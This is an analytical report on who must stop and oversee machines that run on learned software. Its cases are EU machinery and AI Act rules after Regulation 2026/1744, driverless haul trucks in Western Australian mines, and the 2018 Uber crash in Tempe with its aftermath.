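| The manufacturer sends an update to the detector that its risk assessment already covered | No, because the manufacturer planned it |
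| The warehouse installs the slower detector, and the truck now needs a laser scanner connected to its safety controls | Yes, and the warehouse becomes the manufacturer |
| The warehouse installs the slower detector, and a lower top speed is enough to make up for it | Probably not, because the truck needs no new protective device |
| The warehouse retrains the planner for its own aisles and leaves the detector and speed limits alone | No, unless the new routes create a hazard that needs such a device |

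In the second case, the warehouse must reassess the truck, declare on its sole responsibility that the truck complies, and involve a notified body if the new detector is self-evolving. It does not have to repeat tests on other machines that the change does not affect.

The third case shows a weakness in product law, which doesn't require a new assessment even though the change is dangerous until somebody lowers the speed. The manufacturer's original declaration stays in the file. The employer's general duty to provide safe equipment still applies. A clearer rule would require a new test whenever a change lengthens the stopping distance, whatever the remedy.

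The first case depends on what "planned" means. Under the recitals, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. A manufacturer can foresee that it will retrain the detector, but not what errors the retrained detector will make. Merely mentioning future updates in the assessment therefore shouldn't be enough. If the assessment set a test that every new version had to pass, including a maximum reaction time, the warehouse could check updates against it.

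### How machinery left the main part of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its most demanding duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of one, under a law listed in Annex I, if that law requires an outside assessment. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification and the supply of electricity.

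The AI Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, alongside each product's own law. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into those products' own laws. Machinery was in Section A until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved it to Section B. That regulation, part of a package that simplifies the EU's digital rules, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It also postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2027 for products.

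The change to machinery law came late in the negotiations. The bill's final title mentions the Machinery Regulation, but its title in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the amendments that Parliament adopted on 26 March, did not.

Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block these acts within two months. The acts must provide protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show that they comply by following the standards written for the AI Act.

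Between January 2027 and August 2028, the forklift will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own requirements for learned software but not the AI Act's fuller set. The dispute over frozen models also affects whether the AI Act's requirements will apply after that. On the narrow reading, a built-in detector that is frozen is not self-evolving, so the truck would not need assessment by a notified body. The detector would then not be high-risk under the first route, and could be exempt from the August 2028 requirements as well, even though it is the only safeguard protecting pedestrians from the moving truck.

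The same regulation changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, automation, performance or quality control don't count. The detector is clearly a safety component. The planner is harder to classify because its purpose is efficiency, but a route through a crowded aisle could endanger people if the detector then failed. Under the Machinery Regulation, a safety component must be intended to perform a safety function and reach the market as a separate product, so the same software can be a safety component under one law but not the other.

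A new Article 60a lets member states allow manufacturers to test high-risk AI in machinery in real conditions, such as a working warehouse, before they sell it. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The manufacturer must then agree a test plan with the national authority. The framework must include many of the AI Act's existing conditions for such trials, including a time limit and the informed consent of the people involved. Consent is a weak protection for warehouse workers, who may not feel free to refuse their employer. But such trials could supply evidence that a simulator can't, such as how often the detector misses somebody between real shelves.

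### Human oversight and the duty to suspend use

The AI Act's high-risk duties will therefore not apply directly to machinery when they take effect. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, also says that, in practice, the move excludes machinery from the Act's technical obligations. Some of these duties should reach machinery through the delegated acts, but others are not on the list that the Commission has to carry over.

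| Duty in the AI Act | Who has it | Will machinery law take it over? |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can oversee it and stop it (Article 14) | Provider | Yes, by August 2028 |
| Keep the system's automatic logs (Article 19) | Provider | Yes, by August 2028 |
| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider | Yes, by August 2028 |
| Agree in writing what information and access the supplier of a model will give (Article 25) | Provider and supplier | Not on the list |
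| Monitor use, suspend it if there is a risk, and inform workers (Article 26) | Deployer | Not on the list |

"Provider" is the AI Act's term for the firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. For the forklift, this would usually be the manufacturer.

Article 14 requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is behaving abnormally, resist the tendency to trust it too much, override it, and halt it in a safe state. The Machinery Regulation already requires the remote stop for the supervisor, so the forklift will have one even before 2028. But the supervisor may lack the information needed to decide when to use it, for example that the detector works badly when sunlight comes through the loading doors.

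Under Article 26, a deployer, such as a warehouse operator, that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts to use such a system at work. The Commission can't easily add these duties through the delegated acts, because those acts amend a list of requirements for the design and construction of machines, and duties for employers would need another law.

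Without Article 25, a forklift manufacturer has to negotiate for information that the detector's developer would otherwise have to provide under an agreement. A large manufacturer could probably insist on the detector's test results and known weaknesses, but a small one may have to accept whatever a large AI developer offers. Regulation 2026/1744 strengthened Article 25 for the systems it still covers, by naming AI models among the supplies that need such an agreement and by allowing fines for breaches.

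### Water, gas, electricity and road traffic

The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach to critical infrastructure. Annex III lists AI systems used as safety components in managing road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. These systems remain high-risk, and the Act's duties apply to them directly from 2 December 2027.

A waterworks might use a learned model to shut down a pump before the pressure can burst a pipe. The model's supplier has to design it for human oversight, including a way to halt it safely. The waterworks has to put competent people in charge, monitor the model and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. Breaches can bring fines, unlike departures from most American guidance to utilities. But no outside body has to test the model. The supplier assesses it through an internal procedure, and Regulation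 2026/1744 notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III for which notified bodies are involved.

| | Self-evolving detector in a forklift | Pressure safeguard in a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it before use | Notified body, from January 2027 | Its supplier, from December 2027 |
| Duty under the AI Act to suspend risky use | None for the warehouse | Applies to the waterworks |

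The lighter test for infrastructure is hard to justify by the size of the danger. A forklift can kill one or two people, whereas a failure in a gas or water network could affect thousands. One possible reason is that infrastructure operators have their own engineers and often a specialised regulator, while a warehouse may have neither. But that would also suggest that warehouses need more duties spelled out.

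The duty to suspend use is also harder for a utility to meet. A warehouse can park its forklifts and move pallets by hand for a day, but a waterworks that switches off the model needs a conventional controller or trained staff to take over, and it needs to have practised the handover.

The new duties do not apply to a system on the market before 2 December 2027 until someone significantly changes its design. According to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744, one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt all units of the same model. A supplier that sells a single pressure safeguard in November 2027 could therefore go on selling identical ones for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, a deadline that should apply to some municipal waterworks but not private ones.

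The new definition of a safety component also excludes some utility software. A model that adjusts pumps only to save electricity is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people or property. The supplier determines the intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe a borderline product as an energy saver. The part of the definition about failure limits this, because the consequences of a failure don't depend on the supplier's description.

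### The unions' objection and the industry's case

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objected to removing machinery from the AI Act's direct scope because it believed workers would lose protection. The list of duties to be carried over partly supports this objection, because it includes the manufacturer's duties to the authorities but not the employer's duties to workers. Someone who walks past the forklift every day will have no right under the AI Act to be told that a learned model controls its braking. The manufacturer's duties also depend on the Commission. If it misses its August 2028 deadline, only the Machinery Regulation's own rules for learned software will apply.

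Unions have a further reason to want a say in how such safeguards work. At the Commission meeting in 2025, a representative of ETUI, the ETUC's research institute, pointed out that some employers had required workers to wear "detectable" clothing so that a protective device would recognise them. An employer could do the same with the forklift, issuing bright vests instead of asking for a better detector. A worker who forgot the vest would then be unprotected and partly to blame.

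Machinery makers argue that a machine should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. A forklift under both would have had to meet two sets of requirements for its brakes, and might have needed two assessors. When Ireland asked in 2025 whether machinery would need separate notified bodies for its mechanics and its AI, the Commission could not yet answer. The move to Section B largely removes the problem, as the AI Act's new list of codes for notified bodies has none for machinery. The cost of duplication also falls on firms that can least afford it, because about 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, according to the recitals of the Machinery Regulation. And engineers who know how forklifts injure people are better placed to write the rules than AI specialists who also have to cover hiring software and border control.

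This is a good argument for moving the manufacturer's duties, provided the Commission reproduces them in full and on time. It doesn't justify dropping the employer's duties, since a duty to suspend a dangerous system places no burden on employers until there is a reason to use it. EU workplace law already requires employers to provide safe equipment and protects workers who leave their post in serious and imminent danger, so the industry could reply that the employer's duties belong there. But these rules predate learned software and, like the American right to refuse work, do little against a danger that workers can't see. Member states could close the gap, because the Machinery Regulation lets them set rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as these don't require changes to the machine that conflict with the regulation.

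### Taking a forklift off the market

If the detector turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer has to act first. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that its trucks do not comply must immediately correct them, withdraw unsold trucks from sale, or recall trucks that customers already have. It must also immediately tell the national authorities if there is a risk to people.

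National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, also evaluate a truck if they suspect it poses a risk. If an authority finds a breach, it sets the manufacturer a deadline to fix it. If the manufacturer does not meet the deadline, the authority must have the truck withdrawn or recalled, or restrict or ban its sale. It then informs the other member states and the Commission. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other states must take similar action. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

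These powers also cover a truck that is dangerous even though it meets every requirement. This matters for learned software, because a detector can pass all the prescribed tests and still miss people in grey coats. The powers have applied to machines sold under the old directive since July 2023.

The main difficulty for authorities is finding out about a risk. A manufacturer must report one when it believes that its product does not comply. If the detector works as trained but the machine still nearly hits someone, the manufacturer may conclude that it has nothing to report. The AI Act's broader duty to report serious incidents won't apply to machinery until the delegated acts do, and even then it would not cover most near misses. Authorities will often depend on a worker's complaint or on an accident that inspectors investigate.

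The powers also apply to the product rather than to its use in one building. If the forklift is safe in most warehouses but not in one with mirrored doors, a recall across the EU would be excessive. A labour inspector acting under national law would be better placed to stop its use in that warehouse.

### Who pays after an injury

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. A worker injured by the forklift can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the forklift was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so the warehouse can't use it to claim for a broken shelf.

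The directive expressly treats software as a product, whereas lawyers in the Holbrook case in Michigan had to argue about whether the program controlling the robots was a product. In the EU, the detector's developer can be liable along with the truck's manufacturer if the developer's model was a defective component. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. If the warehouse substantially modifies the truck without the manufacturer's involvement, the warehouse can be liable as though it had made the truck.

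Proving that a learned model is defective could be very expensive, so the directive makes proof easier for the injured person. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached a compulsory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A manufacturer that wrongly decided its detector needed no notified body might face such a presumption. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect is likely can be enough.

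Under the liability rules, an injured person generally has three years to sue, but the machinery rules require the forklift's record of its safety decisions to be kept for only one. A worker who waits eighteen months to consult a lawyer may find that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the data showing whether the detector registered them before the truck hit them. The Machinery Regulation also limits the use of that record to proving conformity to an authority, so the manufacturer may dispute whether a court can order its release.

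## Driverless trucks in Australian mines: the employer runs the zone and workers carry the stop

In the iron ore mines of Western Australia, the company that runs the mine has most of the duties for driverless haul trucks, whereas European law places most duties for a driverless forklift on its manufacturer. At some of the mines, everyone who works among the trucks carries a device that can stop them. Australian mines have used such trucks commercially since 2008, so there is a long record of how well this works.

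### Routes, maps and a closed zone

A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or a dump. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu replaces the driver with equipment that includes GPS and gyroscopes to locate the truck, along with radar, lasers, and antennas for Wi-Fi and mobile data, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work*. The excavator's operator marks the loading spot on a touch screen and sends the truck off once it is full, according to Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system*.

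The control system assigns the truck a route between these points on a digital map and gives it permission to use the next stretch of road. Water carts, graders and other manned vehicles broadcast their positions, and a screen in each cab shows the driver which stretches the trucks are about to use. A vehicle without this equipment may enter the zone only with an escort that has it. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a study for NIOSH based partly on visits to ten mines, describes controllers who supervise the fleet from the mine or from a distant city. In *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020), one controller said that each person supervises an average of 25 trucks.

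Most of this does not require AI. Engineers write the rules for speed limits, queues and priority at intersections. GMG, a mining industry group, notes in its safety guidelines that these systems need a site's procedures written in code and will never understand the intent behind them, Mining Magazine reports. Learned software could help interpret the laser and radar readings. However, the trucks at one mine could not tell tumbleweed from a road divider or a vehicle, which suggests they reacted to any object that was big enough. Newer trucks may use more learned software, but the record so far is mainly evidence about closed zones and ways of stopping trucks, with little about learned driving.

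### Five ways to stop a truck

| What triggers the stop | Type | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| The truck's sensors detect an obstacle | Protective | Can come too late at speed, and works poorly in reverse |
| A manned vehicle gets too close to the truck's assigned path | Protective | Works only if the vehicle broadcasts its position |
| The truck loses its wireless link | Protective | The truck may slide out of its lane, and may restart unexpectedly |
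| A controller sends a command | Emergency | The controller has to notice the danger or get a call |
| A worker in the zone presses a stop device | Emergency | The worker has to see the truck in time |

Caterpillar's *Safely boosting your bottom line* describes the A-stop, a stop device that the American manufacturer supplies. Each person who enters the zone carries one, and pressing it immediately stops all the autonomous machines in the area. The transmitter has a range of more than 180 metres, according to the dealer Ring Power.

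Whether 180 metres is enough depends on the truck's speed and how slippery the road is. The table assumes that a worker takes 1.5 seconds to react and press the button, and that the truck then slows by 2 metres per second every second on a good road, or by 1 on a slippery one.

| Truck's speed | Distance covered on a good road | Distance covered on a slippery road |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 48 m | 78 m |
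| 60 km/h | 94 m | 164 m |

The range is therefore just long enough even in the worst of these cases, if the worker sees the truck as soon as it comes within range. A worker who first notices it 30 metres away has to get out of its path.

Hard braking can itself be dangerous. The trucks can't detect that a road is wet, so controllers have to lower speed limits when it rains or when a water cart has just passed. In 2016, a stop command made a truck brake heavily on a freshly watered road. The truck lost traction, slid about 20 metres and came to rest 4 metres outside its lane. A device that stops every truck in the area could cause several such slides at once.

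Whether a controller stops a machine in time depends on what they are watching. In 2018 an autonomous drill rig crossed into an area where people were working, because somebody had entered the wrong boundary in the system. Workers saw it and called the control room, and the rig stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, nobody intervened in time. A trainee supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers was looking for a fault on one of them when another reversed into an excavator. It kept pushing for about 14 seconds, until it lost traction and its control system registered a fault. The trainee's main screen showed a different bulldozer, and no collision-avoidance system was working. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

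Controllers are also often tired. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite observations of controllers who went up to six hours without a break because they had nobody to relieve them.

### What Western Australia expects of each party

Mine operators, manufacturers and the state regulator together wrote the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). A mine may use methods other than those in the code if they are at least as safe. But courts can treat the code as evidence of what was known about a hazard and what the mine could reasonably have done. Inspectors can also refer to it when they order improvements or prohibit an activity.

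| | Supplier | Mine operator | Inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests components and supplies test procedures and performance figures | Accepts the system on site, and retests it after changes | Reviews the mine's plan for introducing the trucks |
| Monitoring | Shares information on remaining risks and maintenance | Audits its own network and investigates incidents | Receives incident reports and publishes lessons |
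| Stopping | Designs the system to shut down safely if parts of it fail | Prepares to isolate the zone and shut down the machines | Can order improvements or prohibit an activity |

The code recommends testing the safety functions, the trucks' performance and the combined system in a separate part of the mine before start-up. The tests should follow the supplier's procedures, and the records should show which version of the system passed. Somebody with authority should approve any software change before it is made, and afterwards the mine should review the system and repeat the acceptance tests. The mine must also retrain and reassess the affected workers when equipment or working methods change. The controls should make the mine at least as safe as one with drivers, even if communications fail, but the code sets no numerical standard for showing this.

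Mines put considerable effort into testing updates. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that this was partly because manufacturers give mines limited information about what has changed. Even a careful employer may not test a function that the manufacturer changed without mentioning it. One software error let a controller bypass an interlock and dump a load at a closed crusher.

The department wrote the code under a 1994 mining safety act. The state moved mine safety to its Work Health and Safety Act in 2022, but WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, the regulator's page for the code, still referred to the old act in February 2025. The requirement for a plan that the inspectorate reviews comes from the 1994 act, so the code is not a reliable guide to current approval procedures. Its practical advice still applies, and a government listing, ABLIS's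 *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, recommends it as a way to meet current duties.

Under the newer law, the operator has to manage traffic as one of the mine's principal hazards. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a separate code last updated on the regulator's site in August 2026, explains how to write the plan for doing so. Equipment designers and suppliers also have safety duties. Workers may stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk, a right similar to the American right to refuse a dangerous task.

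The New South Wales Resources Regulator also concentrates on the site. Its *Principal hazard* (2025) lists five controls that its assessments focus on: mine layout, separation of people from vehicles, collision avoidance, suitable autonomous systems, and reliable isolation of a machine's energy sources.

Western Australia's incident reporting covers more than the reporting planned for machinery in the EU. Under the state's code, a collision, an uncommanded movement or a failure to stop on command is reportable even if nobody is hurt, as are some near misses. The state has published summaries of these reports, so when a truck fails to stop, other mines can learn from it before anyone is injured.

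### Three incidents and the trouble with restarting

In August 2014 a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine collided with a manned water cart on the night shift. The control room had directed the truck to turn right and make a loop towards an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The water cart's driver tried to swerve but had noticed the truck's path too late. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time. The driver had minor injuries. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* attributes the collision to the mine's process for planning and assigning roads. The code of practice, published in 2015, lists the failure to turn a virtual intersection into a real one among the risks mines should assess.

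In December 2019, two driverless trucks stopped as designed after a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, but a near miss followed. The mine believed the trucks had lost communication and sent two operators to board them and drive them away. The trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby manned vehicles had stopped communicating, and the control system keeps trucks away from any vehicle it can't locate. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles in the system, it no longer held the trucks back, and they sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

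*Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from DMIRS, the department then responsible for mine safety, lists several causes: staff could override a critical safeguard, the trucks did not detect people about to board, and the operators did not check the lights that show a truck's mode. The department told mines to define the states in which people may approach a truck and to make those states recognisable in the field. The trucks had stopped but were not in a safe state, because they could resume by themselves. The robot in OSHA's account that struck a worker who had cleaned its sensor could also resume by itself.

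Restarting also caused problems at other mines. In February 2019 a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when it lost its Wi-Fi connection, then reversed into a parked truck after the connection returned. At Goonyella in Queensland, a driverless truck hit an excavator, and the state inspectorate advised mines to review their start-up procedures after communications outages, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. The chief inspector found no defect in the equipment. A mine whose trucks pass every stopping test can therefore still have a dangerous restart procedure.

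The third incident shows a limit of the trucks themselves. In March 2019 two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that one was empty and moving at about 14 km/h, and the other was loaded and moving at 27 km/h. The empty truck lost traction, left its lane and entered the other's path. Nobody is thought to have been working nearby. The regulator ordered the site to keep adequate controls in place during the investigation, according to Fully Loaded, a trucking news outlet. It also stressed that control room operators must verify local conditions. Controllers in Perth cannot feel a truck begin to slide, as a driver would, so they rely on someone at the mine to report the rain.

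### Whether driverless trucks are safer

GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2026, including some equipped for driverless work that may not yet be doing it. China has the most, with 3,843, and Australia is second. A year earlier, Australia had 1,024, according to Mining Technology.

The industry says these trucks have made mines safer. Komatsu's *Loading and haulage solutions* reports no "systems-related injuries" from more than 900 trucks over 17 years. That phrase might exclude an injury like the water-cart driver's, because the regulator traced it to poor road planning. Rates per hour are more informative, and two mining companies have supplied them.

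| Measure | Mostly or wholly driven | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Haul-truck incidents of all kinds at Jimblebar, per million hours | 590 | 51 |
| Near collisions involving trucks at Rio Tinto's surface mines, per million truck hours | 2.76 | 0.27 |

Both comparisons show a fall of about 90%, but neither isolates the effect of removing the driver. Jimblebar's figures compare the start and end of a four-year period that included the switch to driverless trucks, and the mine may also have improved in other ways during that time. Rio Tinto's driverless sites are mostly in Australia, so its figures partly compare countries. On the other hand, underreporting may make the driven trucks look safer than they were, because a driver can keep quiet about a near miss that a driverless truck would record. In one case, a light vehicle passed within 10 metres of a driverless truck at an intersection, and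 the mine's staff found out only from the truck's recording.

The trucks have run for enough hours to make the difference in near collisions convincing. According to Earthmovers Magazine, 300 Komatsu trucks at ten Rio Tinto sites have operated for a total of 8.9 million hours. At Rio Tinto's two rates, that many hours would produce about 25 near collisions for trucks with drivers and two or three for trucks without.

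Evidence on injuries is weaker. If Komatsu's claim holds for those 8.9 million hours, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.34 systems-related injuries per million hours. A safety function with that rate of dangerous failures would reach performance level d. But the figure comes from trucks in a zone with few people on foot, so it can't be applied to places where people walk past all day. The software has also changed over the years.

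No complete count of deaths and injuries is available to compare with those hours. In July 2026 a large truck at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland reversed over a light vehicle, killing one of the two people inside and critically injuring the other, according to Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026). It is unclear whether the truck had a driver. The available figures therefore support the claim of fewer collisions, but do not show how much the risk of death has fallen.

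Whatever these comparisons show, driverless trucks protect drivers by keeping them out of the cab. When lightning struck one in January 2018, a tyre exploded and damaged the truck's upper structure, including the empty cab.

### What a warehouse or a city lacks

The arrangement works largely because one company controls the site. It can reroute a road, refuse entry to an untrained visitor, fit every vehicle with a transmitter and delay a software update. If trucks begin to slide, it can close the haul road without asking anyone. It also bears much of the cost of a collision, since it loses the truck and production.

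A warehouse operator has much of the same authority. It could put transmitters on its forklifts, train its staff and give them stop devices. But people often have to collect goods in the aisles that the forklifts use, and keeping people and forklifts apart would take space and time. Agency workers and visiting lorry drivers may know little about the system. Shelves also block the view, so a worker might see a forklift only when it was a few metres away. A stop device would then be little help, so the forklift would have to detect the person itself.

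In a city, no company can keep untrained people off the road or require pedestrians to carry a transmitter. A driverless car therefore can't rely on the cooperation that a mine gets through training and access rules.

Training has limits, even in a mine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver who passed within 10 metres of a truck trusted it to stop, but it might not have stopped on a wet road. Some newer installations also let driven and driverless trucks share roads, and the control system treats driven trucks as if they were driverless. This lets a mine introduce driverless trucks gradually, but it removes some of the separation that protected people in the earlier zones, and it works only while each driver keeps to the expected path.

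## Driverless cars: a safety driver, a company and a regulator each fail or succeed in stopping

The job of stopping a driverless car on a public street may fall to an employee in the driver's seat, remote staff, the company that runs the fleet or the state that licenses it. Investigators have reconstructed two serious American accidents almost to the tenth of a second, so we can see why each stop came too late or went wrong.

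### Tempe, 2018: a person employed to brake

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, which was still in development. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel as the safety driver, employed to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

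| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
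| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had detected Herzberg early enough, but it never correctly predicted her path. It discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's safety drivers routinely met such pedestrians and trained for them.

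Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, leaving the safety driver to handle the emergency. The system did not warn her when the delay began.

Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and it could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Reaching that limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the system predicted the collision. The table shows the estimated speed at impact if the car had begun braking then, ignoring any lag in the brakes.

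| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 63 km/h |
| At once, within both of Uber's limits | about 56 km/h |
| At once, with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash | about 37 km/h |
| Full 7 metres per second squared from the first instant | about 28 km/h |

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little, because the limit on the build-up mattered more. Changing either one might have made the crash less severe but would not have prevented it.

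The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The real system might have done worse, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which the pedestrian function worked. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command should take priority, which it could have done before testing on public roads.

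### Watching a system that rarely fails

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status, but its data showed no interaction at the time.

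Vasquez's lawyers later said that she was instead looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Vasquez says that Uber told her to monitor these messages continuously, while Uber says she was to do so only when she wasn't driving. If she is right, Uber had given her two tasks that she could not do at once.

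Either way, she was not watching the road. Street lights lit it, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

But people get worse at noticing when a system fails after they have long seen it work. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring. Vasquez had completed the same test route 73 times with the system driving. A safety driver may therefore become less reliable as the software improves, while the company has more reason to think that one person is enough.

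Uber originally put two employees in each car, a driver and a second person who recorded unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it removed the second person and gave the recording to the driver, which let the company run more cars. It also meant that Vasquez had no colleague in the car who might have seen Herzberg or told Vasquez to put the phone away.

Each Uber car had a camera facing the safety driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. These cases should have shown Uber that the policy was not working by itself. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

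When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h).

### One driver prosecuted, no charges against Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

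Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for criminal liability on Uber's part and sent the case back. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme soon after the accident (Fortune, 2019). Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

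Arizona had few rules to enforce before the crash. It did not require a company to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, or to explain how it would keep that person attentive. Uber stopped testing the day after Herzberg's death, a week before the governor suspended it. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application, with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers, and have experts review it before any test.

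### Does the nearest person absorb the blame?

Elish (2019) offers an explanation for this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator had only limited control but is closest to the accident, while the designers and managers who shaped the operator's choices are harder to see.

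Elish develops the idea from two older accidents. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, news reports focused on the operators who shut off the cooling pumps, although the control room had given them misleading information about the water level. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the pilots suddenly had to take over an aircraft that computers normally flew. Elish points out that an autopilot can count as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then fails, the failure is counted as the pilot's.

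Something similar happened in Tempe. Uber's driving system reported no faults and withheld braking as its engineers had intended, so the safety driver's lapse stood out. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Elish, writing before Vasquez's plea, questions whether anyone should have held such a job.

The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. This objection is serious because she had accepted a defined duty, had trained for at least three weeks and had a working brake pedal. Streaming a television show is also different from gradually losing attention. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI-based systems, blames her for inadequate monitoring but adds that failures by others had increased the burden on her.

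Accepting a duty doesn't make a person able to perform it for hours. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) argues that Vasquez, Uber's test driver, had to behave in a way that decades of research show to be unrealistic. Her defined duty is therefore a reason to hold her responsible for using the phone, but not to treat her as an adequate safeguard. Uber chose to rely on her alone, and it had better information than she did about how often its drivers looked away.

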